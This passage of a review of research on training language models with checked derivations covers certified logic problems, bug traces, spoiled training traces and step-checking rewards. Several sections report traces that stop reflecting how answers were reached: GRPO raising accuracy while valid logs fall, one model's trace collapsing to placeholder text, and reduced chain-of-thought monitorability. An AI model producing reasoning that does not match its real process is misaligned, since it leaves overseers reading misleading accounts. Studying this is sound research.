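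Juran and colleagues also wrote a generator that avoids known shortcuts and certifies that every planned step is mandatory. Filtering randomly generated problems would be wasteful, since only 5% of propositional problems with 30 steps need all of them. On the certified problems, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 89% with one to three mandatory steps to 10% with 13 or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of the certified problems, so they are solvable as written.

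### Whether forced steps make better training data

Juran and colleagues tested whether problems that require deep reasoning teach reasoning better, as one would expect. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, on 3,000 examples per run. In these runs, the model learned only to label a conclusion as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and never saw the proofs.

One experiment used two training sets whose proofs had the same planned length, 5.8 steps on average. In one set an average of 5.8 steps were mandatory, and in the other 2.5. The main measure was how often the model preferred the right label out of "entailed" and "contradicted". At first the set with more mandatory steps looked better, by 11 points on QMLTP (a collection of problems about necessity and possibility) and by 3 points on two other tests.

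Most of that lead came from a shortcut based on negation. Deep proofs more often end in a negated statement that contradicts the conclusion, so a model could guess more of the answers in the deep set from negation alone. The model trained on the deep set gained 19 points on QMLTP problems where negation suggests the right label and lost 15 where it suggests the wrong one. The researchers then balanced negation in both sets and repeated the experiment with 14 random seeds. No test showed a clear difference; the largest was 5 points on QMLTP, with an interval from about 0 to 10.

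I doubt many corpora would have passed this check, because few studies look for such cues. Even a comparison that is well matched on length, labels and number of premises can give the wrong answer.

The range of depths did matter. A model trained only on problems with eight or more mandatory steps called 53% of FLD×2's derivable problems neutral. The figure was 2% after training on shallow problems only and 6% after an equal mix of shallow, medium and deep. When the deep-only model chose between the other two labels, it was right 68% of the time, slightly more often than the others. It had become too ready to answer "neutral", which is a definite claim that nothing follows from the premises, rather than an expression of caution. For these problems, that claim was false. Two other small models also did badly on FLD×2 after deep-only training.

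### Mixing kinds of problems

The best training sets mixed problems of different depths and kinds. Juran and colleagues combined ordinary deductions, deductions about necessity and possibility, and problems about Kripke models, which are small sets of "worlds" with facts in each and links between them. In the Kripke problems, the language model has to say whether a formula holds in a given world, which is closer to looking something up in a diagram than to writing a proof. The comparison set contained the same number of deductions, generated in the style of FLD×2 from the same logics and with the same English templates. The figures below are the percentages of correct choices between "entailed" and "contradicted", where guessing would give 50.

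| Test | 0.6B, mixed | 0.6B, FLD×2-style | 8B, mixed | 8B, FLD×2-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 68 | 62 | 86 | 85 |
| ModalBench | 62 | 58 | 74 | 69 |
| FLD×2 | 65 | 59 | 75 | 72 |
| ProverQA | 62 | 55 | 78 | 77 |
| QMLTP | 74 | 58 | 92 | 90 |
| ProofWriter | 86 | 94 | 83 | 87 |

The mixture led on most tests at all four Qwen3 sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, though its lead at 8 billion was small on several tests. The negation cue again explains most of the exception on ProofWriter. The results carried over only partly to SmolLM2, a model from another family.

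Certification itself contributed little to this lead. When the researchers kept the proportions of a mixture but replaced its certified deductions with uncertified ones, accuracy didn't change significantly on any test. Both versions had correct labels, so the experiment didn't test the effect of wrong ones. The result suggests that, when labels are correct, variety matters more than whether each proof is free of shortcuts.

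A training mixture can also lead models to treat missing information as false. The Kripke examples listed every fact about their worlds, so anything not listed was false. Models trained on them treated FOLIO's ordinary English the same way, labelling 33% of its neutral conclusions as contradicted, up from 25% without the Kripke examples. Hiding some of the facts and labelling the affected questions neutral, in a larger training set, reduced the figure to 26%.

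Whatever mixture they were trained on, the models usually still answered "entailed" after the researchers deleted a premise that every proof needs. The test grouped each original problem with a version missing the premise and a version with the conclusion negated. Models trained on the best mixture got all three right in only 34% of groups. The changed rule problem has the same kind of gap, since p4 needs p6 and nothing yields p6. The models had learned from thousands of correct labels to recognize what a derivable conclusion looks like, but had learned much less about whether the derivation was there.

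### Writing the proof as well as the label

If derivations help a model find answers, a model trained to write them should be more accurate than one trained only on labels. Juran and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Accuracy did not change when the proof came after the label. When the proof came first, so that it could inform the answer, accuracy rose 3 points on problems in the training logic and fell 7 points on FLD×2.

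The proofs did improve in one respect. When a program checked whether the premises a proof cited were enough to give the answer, the 0.6-billion-parameter model passed on 63% of new problems after training on certified proofs and on 30% after training on ordinary ones. On problems with 11 to 15 mandatory steps, the figures were 67% and 12%. However, the test problems came from the certified generator, which favored the model trained on certified proofs. On FLD×2, the model passed on 17% of problems after training on certified proofs and 20% after training on ordinary ones. The program also did not check the intermediate steps, so a proof could pass by citing the right premises even if it reasoned badly from them.

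Training on certified proofs made the model better at choosing premises. But it still tended to answer neutral problems with a proof, which can't be valid for such problems, even though a third of its training examples were neutral.

### Traces of buggy programs

Program analysis provides checked derivations about software that people use. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026), the task is to decide whether a C program has a given property, such as always finishing. One test program subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches zero. If the number is odd, it skips past zero and wraps around to a huge value, so the program never stops. To answer correctly, a model has to consider odd inputs and know how C stores numbers.

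Symbolic execution can find such cases by running a program with an unknown input, x, following each branch, and recording the condition on x that leads to it. Bayer and colleagues ran the symbolic execution tool Soteria on about a million C files from public code and got roughly 34,000 usable traces. They kept the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that an error occurs on every possible input. Training Qwen3-8B on these took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

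The test had 500 programs from a competition for verification tools, half with the property and half without it. The columns give the percentage of correct verdicts in each half.

| Training data | Reasoning before the answer | Property holds | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 90.7 | 49.4 |
| None | Yes | 85.4 | 48.0 |
| The 3,208 C files alone | No | 87.4 | 40.2 |
| All 34,495 traces | No | 83.8 | 39.9 |
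| 3,208 bug traces | No | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| 3,208 bug traces | Yes | 78.0 | 67.3 |

Violation detection rose by 17.9 points when the trained model could also reason step by step before answering. Accuracy averaged over the two groups, programs with violations and programs without them, rose much less, from 70.1% to 72.7%. Without step-by-step reasoning, training on the traces raised accuracy by 7.3 points on programs with violations and lowered it by 10.7 points on programs without them. A model that had only become more inclined to answer "violated" could produce the same pattern.

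Unfinished answers account for the drop in accuracy on programs where the property held. The trained model ran out of space on 13.4% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for the original model, and the scoring counted those as wrong. Among answers that reached a verdict, accuracy went from 91.2% to 90.8% where the property held and from 50.8% to 77.1% where it didn't. The trained model did get better at finding bugs, but it is unclear by how much, because the unfinished tasks may have been the harder ones.

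The bare C files are a good control because they are the same 3,208 programs without the traces, and training on them lowered detection. But the traces add both an account of how the program runs and the information that it has a bug, and this control can't separate their effects. Training on deliberately corrupted traces could, and other researchers have tried that on different tasks. The run with all the traces also suggests that too much machine-generated analysis can hurt, since ten times as much made the model worse than no training.

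The training also improved detection of programs that never finish, which Soteria doesn't check for, from 78.5% to 94.5%. Gains on two other kinds of violation that Soteria doesn't check for were smaller and not statistically significant. These results cover only C programs of under 400 lines, and the models had to give only a verdict, without a failing input or any other certificate. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 86.5% overall with reasoning and no special training.

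### Checking reasoning in ordinary language

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) tried to extend checking to medical and legal questions. A language model translates each step of an answer into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the formula follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, to support the step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" given a birth year of 2005, it might add the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

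The solver's part is exact, but the language model can make mistakes in the translation and the added premises. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts supplied, the method accepted only a quarter of the answers, and 84.3% of those were correct, compared with 81.4% of all answers. On ProofWriter, it accepted 45%, and 94.1% of those were correct, compared with 75.8% of all answers.

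Feng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,200 accepted traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The control was the same model trained on randomly chosen traces from the same source.

| Qwen2.5-7B | BioASQ accuracy | BioASQ traces accepted | ProofWriter accuracy | ProofWriter traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.4% | 22.8% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Random traces | 78.5% | 22.9% | 47.3% | 24.6% |
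| Accepted traces | 79.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| Accepted traces, then preference training | 79.4% | 26.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Training on accepted traces beat training on random ones by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 on ProofWriter. But the accepted traces also had more correct answers, as Feng and colleagues point out. The gain was larger on ProofWriter, where acceptance predicts correct answers much better. A fairer control would be random traces with the same share of correct answers. If that closed the gap, checking the steps would have helped only by selecting traces with correct answers, which an answer key could also do. Checking could still be useful where there is no answer key.

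Training a model to imitate accepted traces didn't raise the acceptance rate of its own traces. On BioASQ the rate was the same as after training on random traces, and on ProofWriter it was slightly lower. It rose by about 4 points only after preference training, in which the model learned from pairs of traces to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. A model that only copies good examples may not learn what was wrong with the bad ones. Reinforcement learning that rewards valid steps also provides a contrast between good and bad examples.

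### Tests of factual knowledge

None of these studies tested the trained models on a benchmark for false factual claims. The closest evidence comes from general exams. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, FLD×2 training raised Llama's score from 65.3% to 65.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 78.7% to 79.5% at 70 billion. The larger model also gained 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, but stayed at 98.5% on SciQ, a set of science questions. Since the FLD×2 corpus contains no real facts, Morishita and colleagues reason that any benefit must come from better use of what the model had already learned. Training on Marchiafava's propositional proofs lowered scores on a revised MMLU by 0.5 points for the larger model and 2.6 for the smaller.

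Multiple-choice exams can't show whether a model makes things up, because every question lists the right answer and a wrong guess carries no penalty. BioASQ is closer to real use, but it supplies the relevant abstracts, so a model can do well by reading them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually doesn't supply an abstract. These experiments don't show whether training on proofs would make the chatbot more likely to admit it doesn't know.

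## Experiments that spoil the training derivations

Training on traces of buggy C programs made a model better at finding bugs, but that experiment couldn't show whether the traces had to be correct. A direct test trains one model on correct derivations and a second on the same problems and answers with spoiled derivations. A third model, trained on answers alone, provides a baseline for measuring how much the derivations help. If spoiled derivations help as much as correct ones, correctness didn't cause the gain. If they help no more than answers alone, the gain depended on what the correct derivations contained.

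### Search logs from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training derivations are logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. Each cell's score is the number of steps taken to reach it from the start plus the number of rows and columns between it and the goal, ignoring walls. A cell four steps from the start, with two rows and three columns to go, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* explores the cell with the lowest score, adds its open neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. A program can replay the log and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall.

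In the spoiled training set, each maze came with the log of a different maze, followed by its own correct path. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which the model found a path, even if it wasn't the shortest. Neither training set contained any of the caves, which are made by carving a random walk through solid wall.

| Training mazes | Logs in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
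| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors without loops | From other mazes | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | From other mazes | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on the wrong logs did at least as well as the others, and much better on mazes with randomly placed walls. A second run with a different random seed gave the same order (64.9% and 86.8% on mazes with random walls). These models wrote logs for some other maze, so none of their logs was valid, but they then usually gave a correct path through the maze they were given.

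The corridor model trained on correct logs did not learn the algorithm in a general form either. It solved only 5 of 100 grids without a maze, and it often kept writing until it ran out of space.

Swapping some of the logs gave lower accuracy than swapping all of them. In smaller runs with 50,000 corridor mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the logs swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped, while models trained on fully swapped logs matched or beat those trained on correct logs. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture may have trouble learning whether to rely on the log or ignore it.

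GRPO training then raised accuracy without reliably improving the logs. On mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding corridor model also became more accurate, but its share of valid logs stayed near 98%, so GRPO doesn't always cause this decline.

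The evidence against needing correct logs is weaker for a pretrained model. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the logs written in English. On new mazes of the same kind, it scored 99.7% after training on answers alone, 100% with correct logs and 98.0% with wrong ones. On an unfamiliar kind with longer corridors, it scored 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Correct logs beat wrong ones on all five kinds of maze. The researchers call these results largely consistent with the main experiment, because even wrong logs greatly improved on the original model's 1.3%. But training on answers alone helped about as much, so the wrong logs seem to have added nothing. The researchers also point out that Qwen's pretraining may have included mazes.

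### Word problems with spoiled steps

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar test on iGSM, which generated the synthetic word problems they used to compare answers with traces. In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 39 becomes 16.

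```
ilea per manatee               w = 18
manatees per salt marsh        A = 3 + w = 21
salivary glands per manatee    Q = A = 21
organs per manatee             m = Q + w = 39 → 16
organs per salt marsh          z = A × m = 336 → 14
```

This counts as five operations. The problem doesn't define the last two quantities, so the model has to infer that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands. It also has to ignore an irrelevant sentence about walruses.

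The checker makes four tests:

- every name in a step has an earlier definition;
- each step uses exactly the quantities it should;
- the arithmetic is right;
- the trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing m = A + w would fail the second test, even though A and Q are both 21.

These small models were trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. For one spoiled set, the researchers replaced each trace with one from an unrelated problem. For others, they shuffled the tokens of the first sentences and left the rest alone. They call the mildest version "10% shuffled", but it affects about 21% of the tokens because it shuffles whole sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems of three lengths.

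| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

No model trained on spoiled traces wrote a valid trace. The accuracy figures below 20% are little or no better than always answering "0".

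Swapped traces did not help here. Across all problems of up to 15 operations, the model trained on them got 82% right, compared with 88% for the model that wrote no trace. Most of those problems are short enough to solve without writing anything down. On a problem about the bones of a shark, the swapped model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer, 11.

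The lightly shuffled traces worked as well as clean ones. Their small lead at 23 operations is not meaningful, since two clean runs differed by ten points there. None of the shuffled traces is valid, but most of each one is a normal derivation, and the scrambled part still contains the names and values from the missing steps. To write that part for a new problem, the model presumably has to work out many of the same values. The experiment shows that a trace can be useful without passing a strict checker, but not that its content doesn't matter. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model still did far better than with no trace, though much worse than with clean ones.

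### Why wrong traces helped with mazes

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two kinds of problem are hard in different ways. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer iGSM problem needs more steps in sequence. Their model passes each token through 12 layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write down a result and read it back. An irrelevant trace, such as one about canned peas, gives it nowhere to write that result.

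This explains why swapped traces failed on long word problems, but not why they helped so much with mazes, where the small corridor model scored 83.3% with them and 10.0% without. A log from the wrong maze may still teach general facts, such as which cells are next to each other. The extra tokens may also help, whatever their content. In earlier work that the iGSM paper cites, rows of meaningless filler tokens helped with a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but didn't replace ordinary step-by-step traces. Wrong logs didn't help Qwen3-8B, perhaps because it had already learned whatever the smaller model learned from them.

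### Right answers after wrong steps

Even the clean iGSM model wrote invalid traces for some of its correct answers. The share rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long made little difference.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. The checker couldn't parse 352 of these traces, and another 377 used the wrong quantity in a step. Of those 377, 234 still reached the correct answer because the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, and 119 because the trace later multiplied the error by zero. Such coincidences are common with only 23 possible values and many zeros. In ordinary arithmetic, fewer faulty derivations would probably reach the correct answer.

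A user who could run the checker would still learn a lot about which answers to trust. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. The user would learn less from a correct answer about whether its trace is valid.

Maze models showed the same decline. In a separate test, a corridor model trained on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens wrote valid logs for 87.9% of its correct paths on problems that needed logs of that length, but for 51.8% on problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

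A model can also leave unnecessary steps out of its traces because its training traces left them out. The paper that introduced iGSM reported that its models computed only the quantities a question needed, and presented this as evidence of planning. But all the training traces had that property. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of this model's traces left out everything unnecessary, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. It was less accurate than the clean model at 15 operations (86.5%) but more accurate at 23 (68.7%).

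The researchers also changed the question without changing the rest of the problem. At 20 operations, the clean model computed something unnecessary in 3.7% of the problems it answered correctly, up from 0.4%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity the original question asked for. For example, if the manatee question asked only about salivary glands, the model would tend to go on to count all the organs.

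### Wrong facts before right answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested pretrained models on questions about supplied text. One example is who else employed a man during his time at a certain university. A correct trace contains the type of question ("during") and the fact from the text that answers it: he worked for a museum from 1964 to 1975. A spoiled trace contains the wrong type and the wrong fact, but the correct answer still follows. The table gives answer accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets: CoTemp (overlapping events), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple stories).

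| Training traces | CoTemp, Qwen | CoTemp, Llama | MARCO, Qwen | MARCO, Llama | bAbI, Qwen | bAbI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 44.7 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Correct | 52.9 | 39.6 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Incorrect | 63.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 | 28.9 | 95.2 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces gave the best answers only on MARCO. On CoTemp, it did worse than training without traces. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, correct traces beat incorrect ones on CoTemp (82.0% to 79.3%), and training without traces did slightly better than either (82.9%).

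These traces are a weak test of derivations because they contain only a label and a quotation, with no steps between them. The spoiling may also have worked poorly, since on CoTemp the models trained to quote wrong facts still scored 57% and 74% for quoting the right one. The results do show that adding correct intermediate text can lower accuracy when a model can find the answer directly.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace, with 25 people seeing each kind. Training on the long traces of DeepSeek-R1 usually produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces lowest for clarity, at about 3.4 out of 5. They rated the short correct traces about 4.8, though training on these produced the least accurate models in that comparison. A developer who picks training traces by how sensible they look to readers may therefore get a less accurate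 model.

### Mistakes that models really make

Developers have to decide whether to discard solutions with wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained several open models on either the 22,222 solutions with right answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones. Across five maths benchmarks, models trained only on solutions with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on solutions with right answers.

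The models even improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved about 13% of these problems before this training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on right ones. Yu and colleagues infer that the models mainly learn habits such as breaking up a problem and continuing a long argument. But the team sorted solutions by final answer and didn't check the steps. A long solution with one mistake is mostly sound, so these wrong solutions are probably closer to the lightly shuffled traces than to the swapped ones.

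Deliberate, repeated mistakes do more harm. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a program to insert errors, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into solutions of grade-school word problems and carry them through the later steps. They trained separate copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on 360 spoiled versions of the data and one correct version. With correct data, the model solved 43.6% of test problems in at least one of two attempts. When every training example contained an error, it solved an average of 13.8%.

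That average includes versions with wrong final answers. Wrong traces followed by right answers did the least damage, and right traces followed by wrong answers did the most. Each version also repeated one type of error in the same place, either the first or the last equation, so the model could have learned the error as a rule. The varied mistakes in Yu's data would be harder to learn as a rule.

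GRPO then brought the average back to about 60% at every level of spoiling, within half a point of the result after correct training data. It reached 69.3% after supervised training on just eight very short traces, each containing a wrong sum, but only 35.0% with no supervised training first. Misra and colleagues argue that the supervised stage mainly teaches the layout of a solution and that reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. However, they measured only the accuracy of answers, and the maze experiments show that answers can improve while the traces get worse.

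### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Puduppully and colleagues stress that a model may have reasoned internally even when its trace is invalid. The model that wrote about canned peas must have worked out the shark's bones outside its trace. Their model trained without traces solved 97% of problems with six operations and 49% with eleven, which gives an idea of how much a small network can work out internally. It takes separate measurements to show that a model used a valid trace, including when the model was trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers also warn against applying their figures directly to the largest models, because their own models are small and were trained on synthetic problems.

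Larger models can probably do more reasoning without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a written trace when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. As pretraining improves, models may need traces only for longer problems, so a valid trace for a shorter problem will be weaker evidence of how the model found its answer.

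## Reinforcement learning experiments that check each step

GRPO made the maze models more accurate but did not reliably improve their search logs, which did not affect the reward. Developers can also reward valid steps, and several experiments from 2026 test whether this improves the reasoning, the answers or both.

### What outcome rewards alone do to a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of traces before and after RLVR. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning, is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace of T tokens. Then

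```
importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)    for k = 1 to T
```

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 when they are equal to 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 through the first half of the trace and 0.9 after that. The divergence from the final probability is about 0.40 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average over the trace is about 0.20. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token on, the importance is 0, because the trace made no difference to the answer.

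The second property, Sufficiency of Reasoning, is whether the trace alone is enough to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, give the trace to a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, and ask it for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

```
sufficiency = 1 if answer(question, trace) = answer(trace), otherwise 0
```

This is a lenient test. The two answers have to match but don't have to be right, and the trace can leave out steps.

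Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with programs that grade the answers. Accuracy generally rose, but importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, importance ended below 0.1. In another run, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on a number puzzle, and by the end its whole trace was the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

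The models probably didn't need a trace for many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason first were about 5 points less accurate than the direct-answer models. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate.

A little supervised training before RLVR helped on eight tasks where importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero. RLVR alone left sufficiency below 0.1 and accuracy around 30% on these tasks. After supervised training on 64 traces from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, RLVR brought importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, reaching 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. The traces didn't include the final answers, so the model was learning how to reason about the tasks. Adding either measure to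 the outcome reward also raised both measures, without expert traces and with about the same accuracy.

Outcome rewards can improve traces on some measures. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, RLVR alone raised importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But the paper's example of a trace after this training is invalid. The question asks for the area above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|. That region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A trace can determine the model's answer and lead a reader to the same answer even when its steps are wrong, so finding such errors requires checking the steps themselves.

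### Testing whether a step follows

The first rewards for individual steps relied on human judgment. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers, and found faulty steps behind many correct answers to word problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) continued this work in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In this approach, people label each step as right or wrong, and a model learns to predict the labels. Labelling proofs this way is very expensive, but when the steps are in formal logic, a program can label them instead.

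*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) presents a training method called PROOF-R1. The model first reasons freely, then writes its proof as a list of formal steps. Each step lists the premises or earlier steps it uses, one conclusion, and the logical rule that connects them. A solver checks each step by testing whether the cited formulas and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows.

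The paper illustrates this with a common fallacy. Managers have access, and Alex is not a manager, so a model concludes that Alex has no access. The solver tests these three statements:

```
if Alex is a manager, Alex has access     premise
Alex is not a manager                     premise
Alex has access                           negated conclusion
```

All three are true if Alex has access for some other reason, so the solver rejects the step. A valid proof uses the fact that Alex is an engineer:

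```
if Alex is an engineer, Alex has access   premise
Alex is an engineer                       premise
Alex does not have access                 negated conclusion
```

These statements can't all be true, so the conclusion that Alex has access passes the test. The test requires consistent premises, since anything follows from a contradiction.

The checker doesn't add a rejected conclusion to the available facts, so any later step that cites it fails too. The checker also tests whether each step correctly applies the rule it names and whether it adds anything new. A step scores 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step fails another test, and 1 if it passes everything.

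### Which steps get credit for the answer

A valid step can be irrelevant to the answer, so PROOF-R1 traces citations from the final answer back to the premises, and only steps on these paths share in the outcome reward. Every step still gets its own check score, minus a running average for steps that use the same rule. This adjusted score has three times the weight of the outcome reward.

Suppose the running average is 0.6 and 2 of 8 sampled answers are right. The outcome part for a right answer is then +1.73, as in the original version of GRPO. Leaving aside some further adjustments in the training code, the steps in a right answer get these advantages:

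| Step | Check part | Outcome part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test, and the answer depends on it | 3 × (1.0 − 0.6) = +1.2 | +1.73 | +2.93 |
| Passes every test, but the answer doesn't use it | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Doesn't follow, but the answer depends on it | 3 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −1.5 | +1.73 | +0.23 |
| Doesn't follow, and the answer doesn't use it | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The third row shows a weakness of adding the two parts together. When right answers are rare, training can make an invalid step slightly more likely because the step led to a right answer. If 6 of the 8 answers were right, the outcome part would be only +0.58 and the same step would get a total of −0.92.

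### What PROOF-R1 improved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic problems, and tested it on two other sets. The supervised model in the table learned to imitate verified proofs from ProverQA. A step is rule-valid if it follows from what it cites and correctly applies the rule it names.

| Test and training | Correct answers | Steps that follow | Rule-valid steps |
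|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, no extra training | 80.9% | 77.1% | 51.8% |
| ProofWriter, supervised | 82.2% | 64.7% | 41.0% |
| ProofWriter, PROOF-R1 | 94.9% | 97.6% | 85.5% |
| FOLIO, no extra training | 88.9% | 64.5% | 38.9% |
| FOLIO, supervised | 85.6% | 63.2% | 41.0% |
| FOLIO, PROOF-R1 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 59.7% |

The FOLIO test had 51 problems with three attempts at each, so the gain in accuracy amounts to only three more correct answers. The gain in rule-valid steps was much larger and extended to rules about "all" and "some" that the training problems didn't use, where the share of rule-valid steps rose from 35% to 63%. Training the model to imitate verified proofs made its steps less likely to follow logically on both tests. This resembles the earlier result that imitating solver-checked traces didn't raise the acceptance rate.

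The 14-point gain in accuracy on ProofWriter is harder to interpret. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with outcome rewards alone, so some or all of the gain may come from reinforcement learning on logic problems rather than from the step checks.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, are better evidence. The table gives results on the hardest ProverQA problems.

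| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B, rule-valid steps | Qwen3-8B, correct answers | Qwen3-8B, rule-valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step checks | 37.9% | 11.7% | 90.3% | 57.7% |
| Without tracing credit back from the answer | 41.4% | 16.7% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Full method | 44.9% | 19.4% | 92.6% | 90.2% |

For Qwen3-8B, the step checks added 32 points to the share of rule-valid steps but only about 2 points to accuracy. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, they added 7 or 8 points to each measure. Even with the full method, four out of five of Qwen2.5-7B's steps on these problems failed the strict test.

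On ProverQA as a whole, two systems that call Qwen3-8B repeatedly for each problem were slightly more accurate than PROOF-R1, but they generated about 8 and 10 times as much text. PROOF-R1 again did better on the proofs, with 94.4% of its steps rule-valid, 5 points more than the best alternative.

The solver seems reliable, since the pass rates didn't change when Zhang and colleagues rechecked 6,129 responses with three other programs. The main limit is that PROOF-R1 supplies every premise and possible answer in formal logic as well as in English, so the model never has to work out what an ambiguous sentence means or which background facts it assumes. A question about a contract or a company would need that work first, and a mistake in it could make a valid proof irrelevant.

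The solver also checks only the list of formal steps, not the free reasoning that comes before it. The model may already have found its answer by the time it writes the proof. Yu and colleagues measured whether the answer depends on the trace for ordinary traces, but this study didn't do the same for its proofs.

### Learned scores as a supplement

For most steps in a competition maths solution, no simple program can test whether the step follows from earlier ones. Two other methods use a learned verifier to score the steps. Since the scores can be wrong, both methods give priority to the check of the final answer.

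Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) describe the first in *VeriGate*. It uses the step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, which is when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got every sampled answer wrong on 46% of MATH problems. Like the step-scoring version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, VeriGate adds each step's score to those of all later steps, but it normalizes the totals instead of the individual scores. For example, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 before normalization. Because the scores are positive, early steps and longer solutions tend to get higher totals even when their steps are no better.

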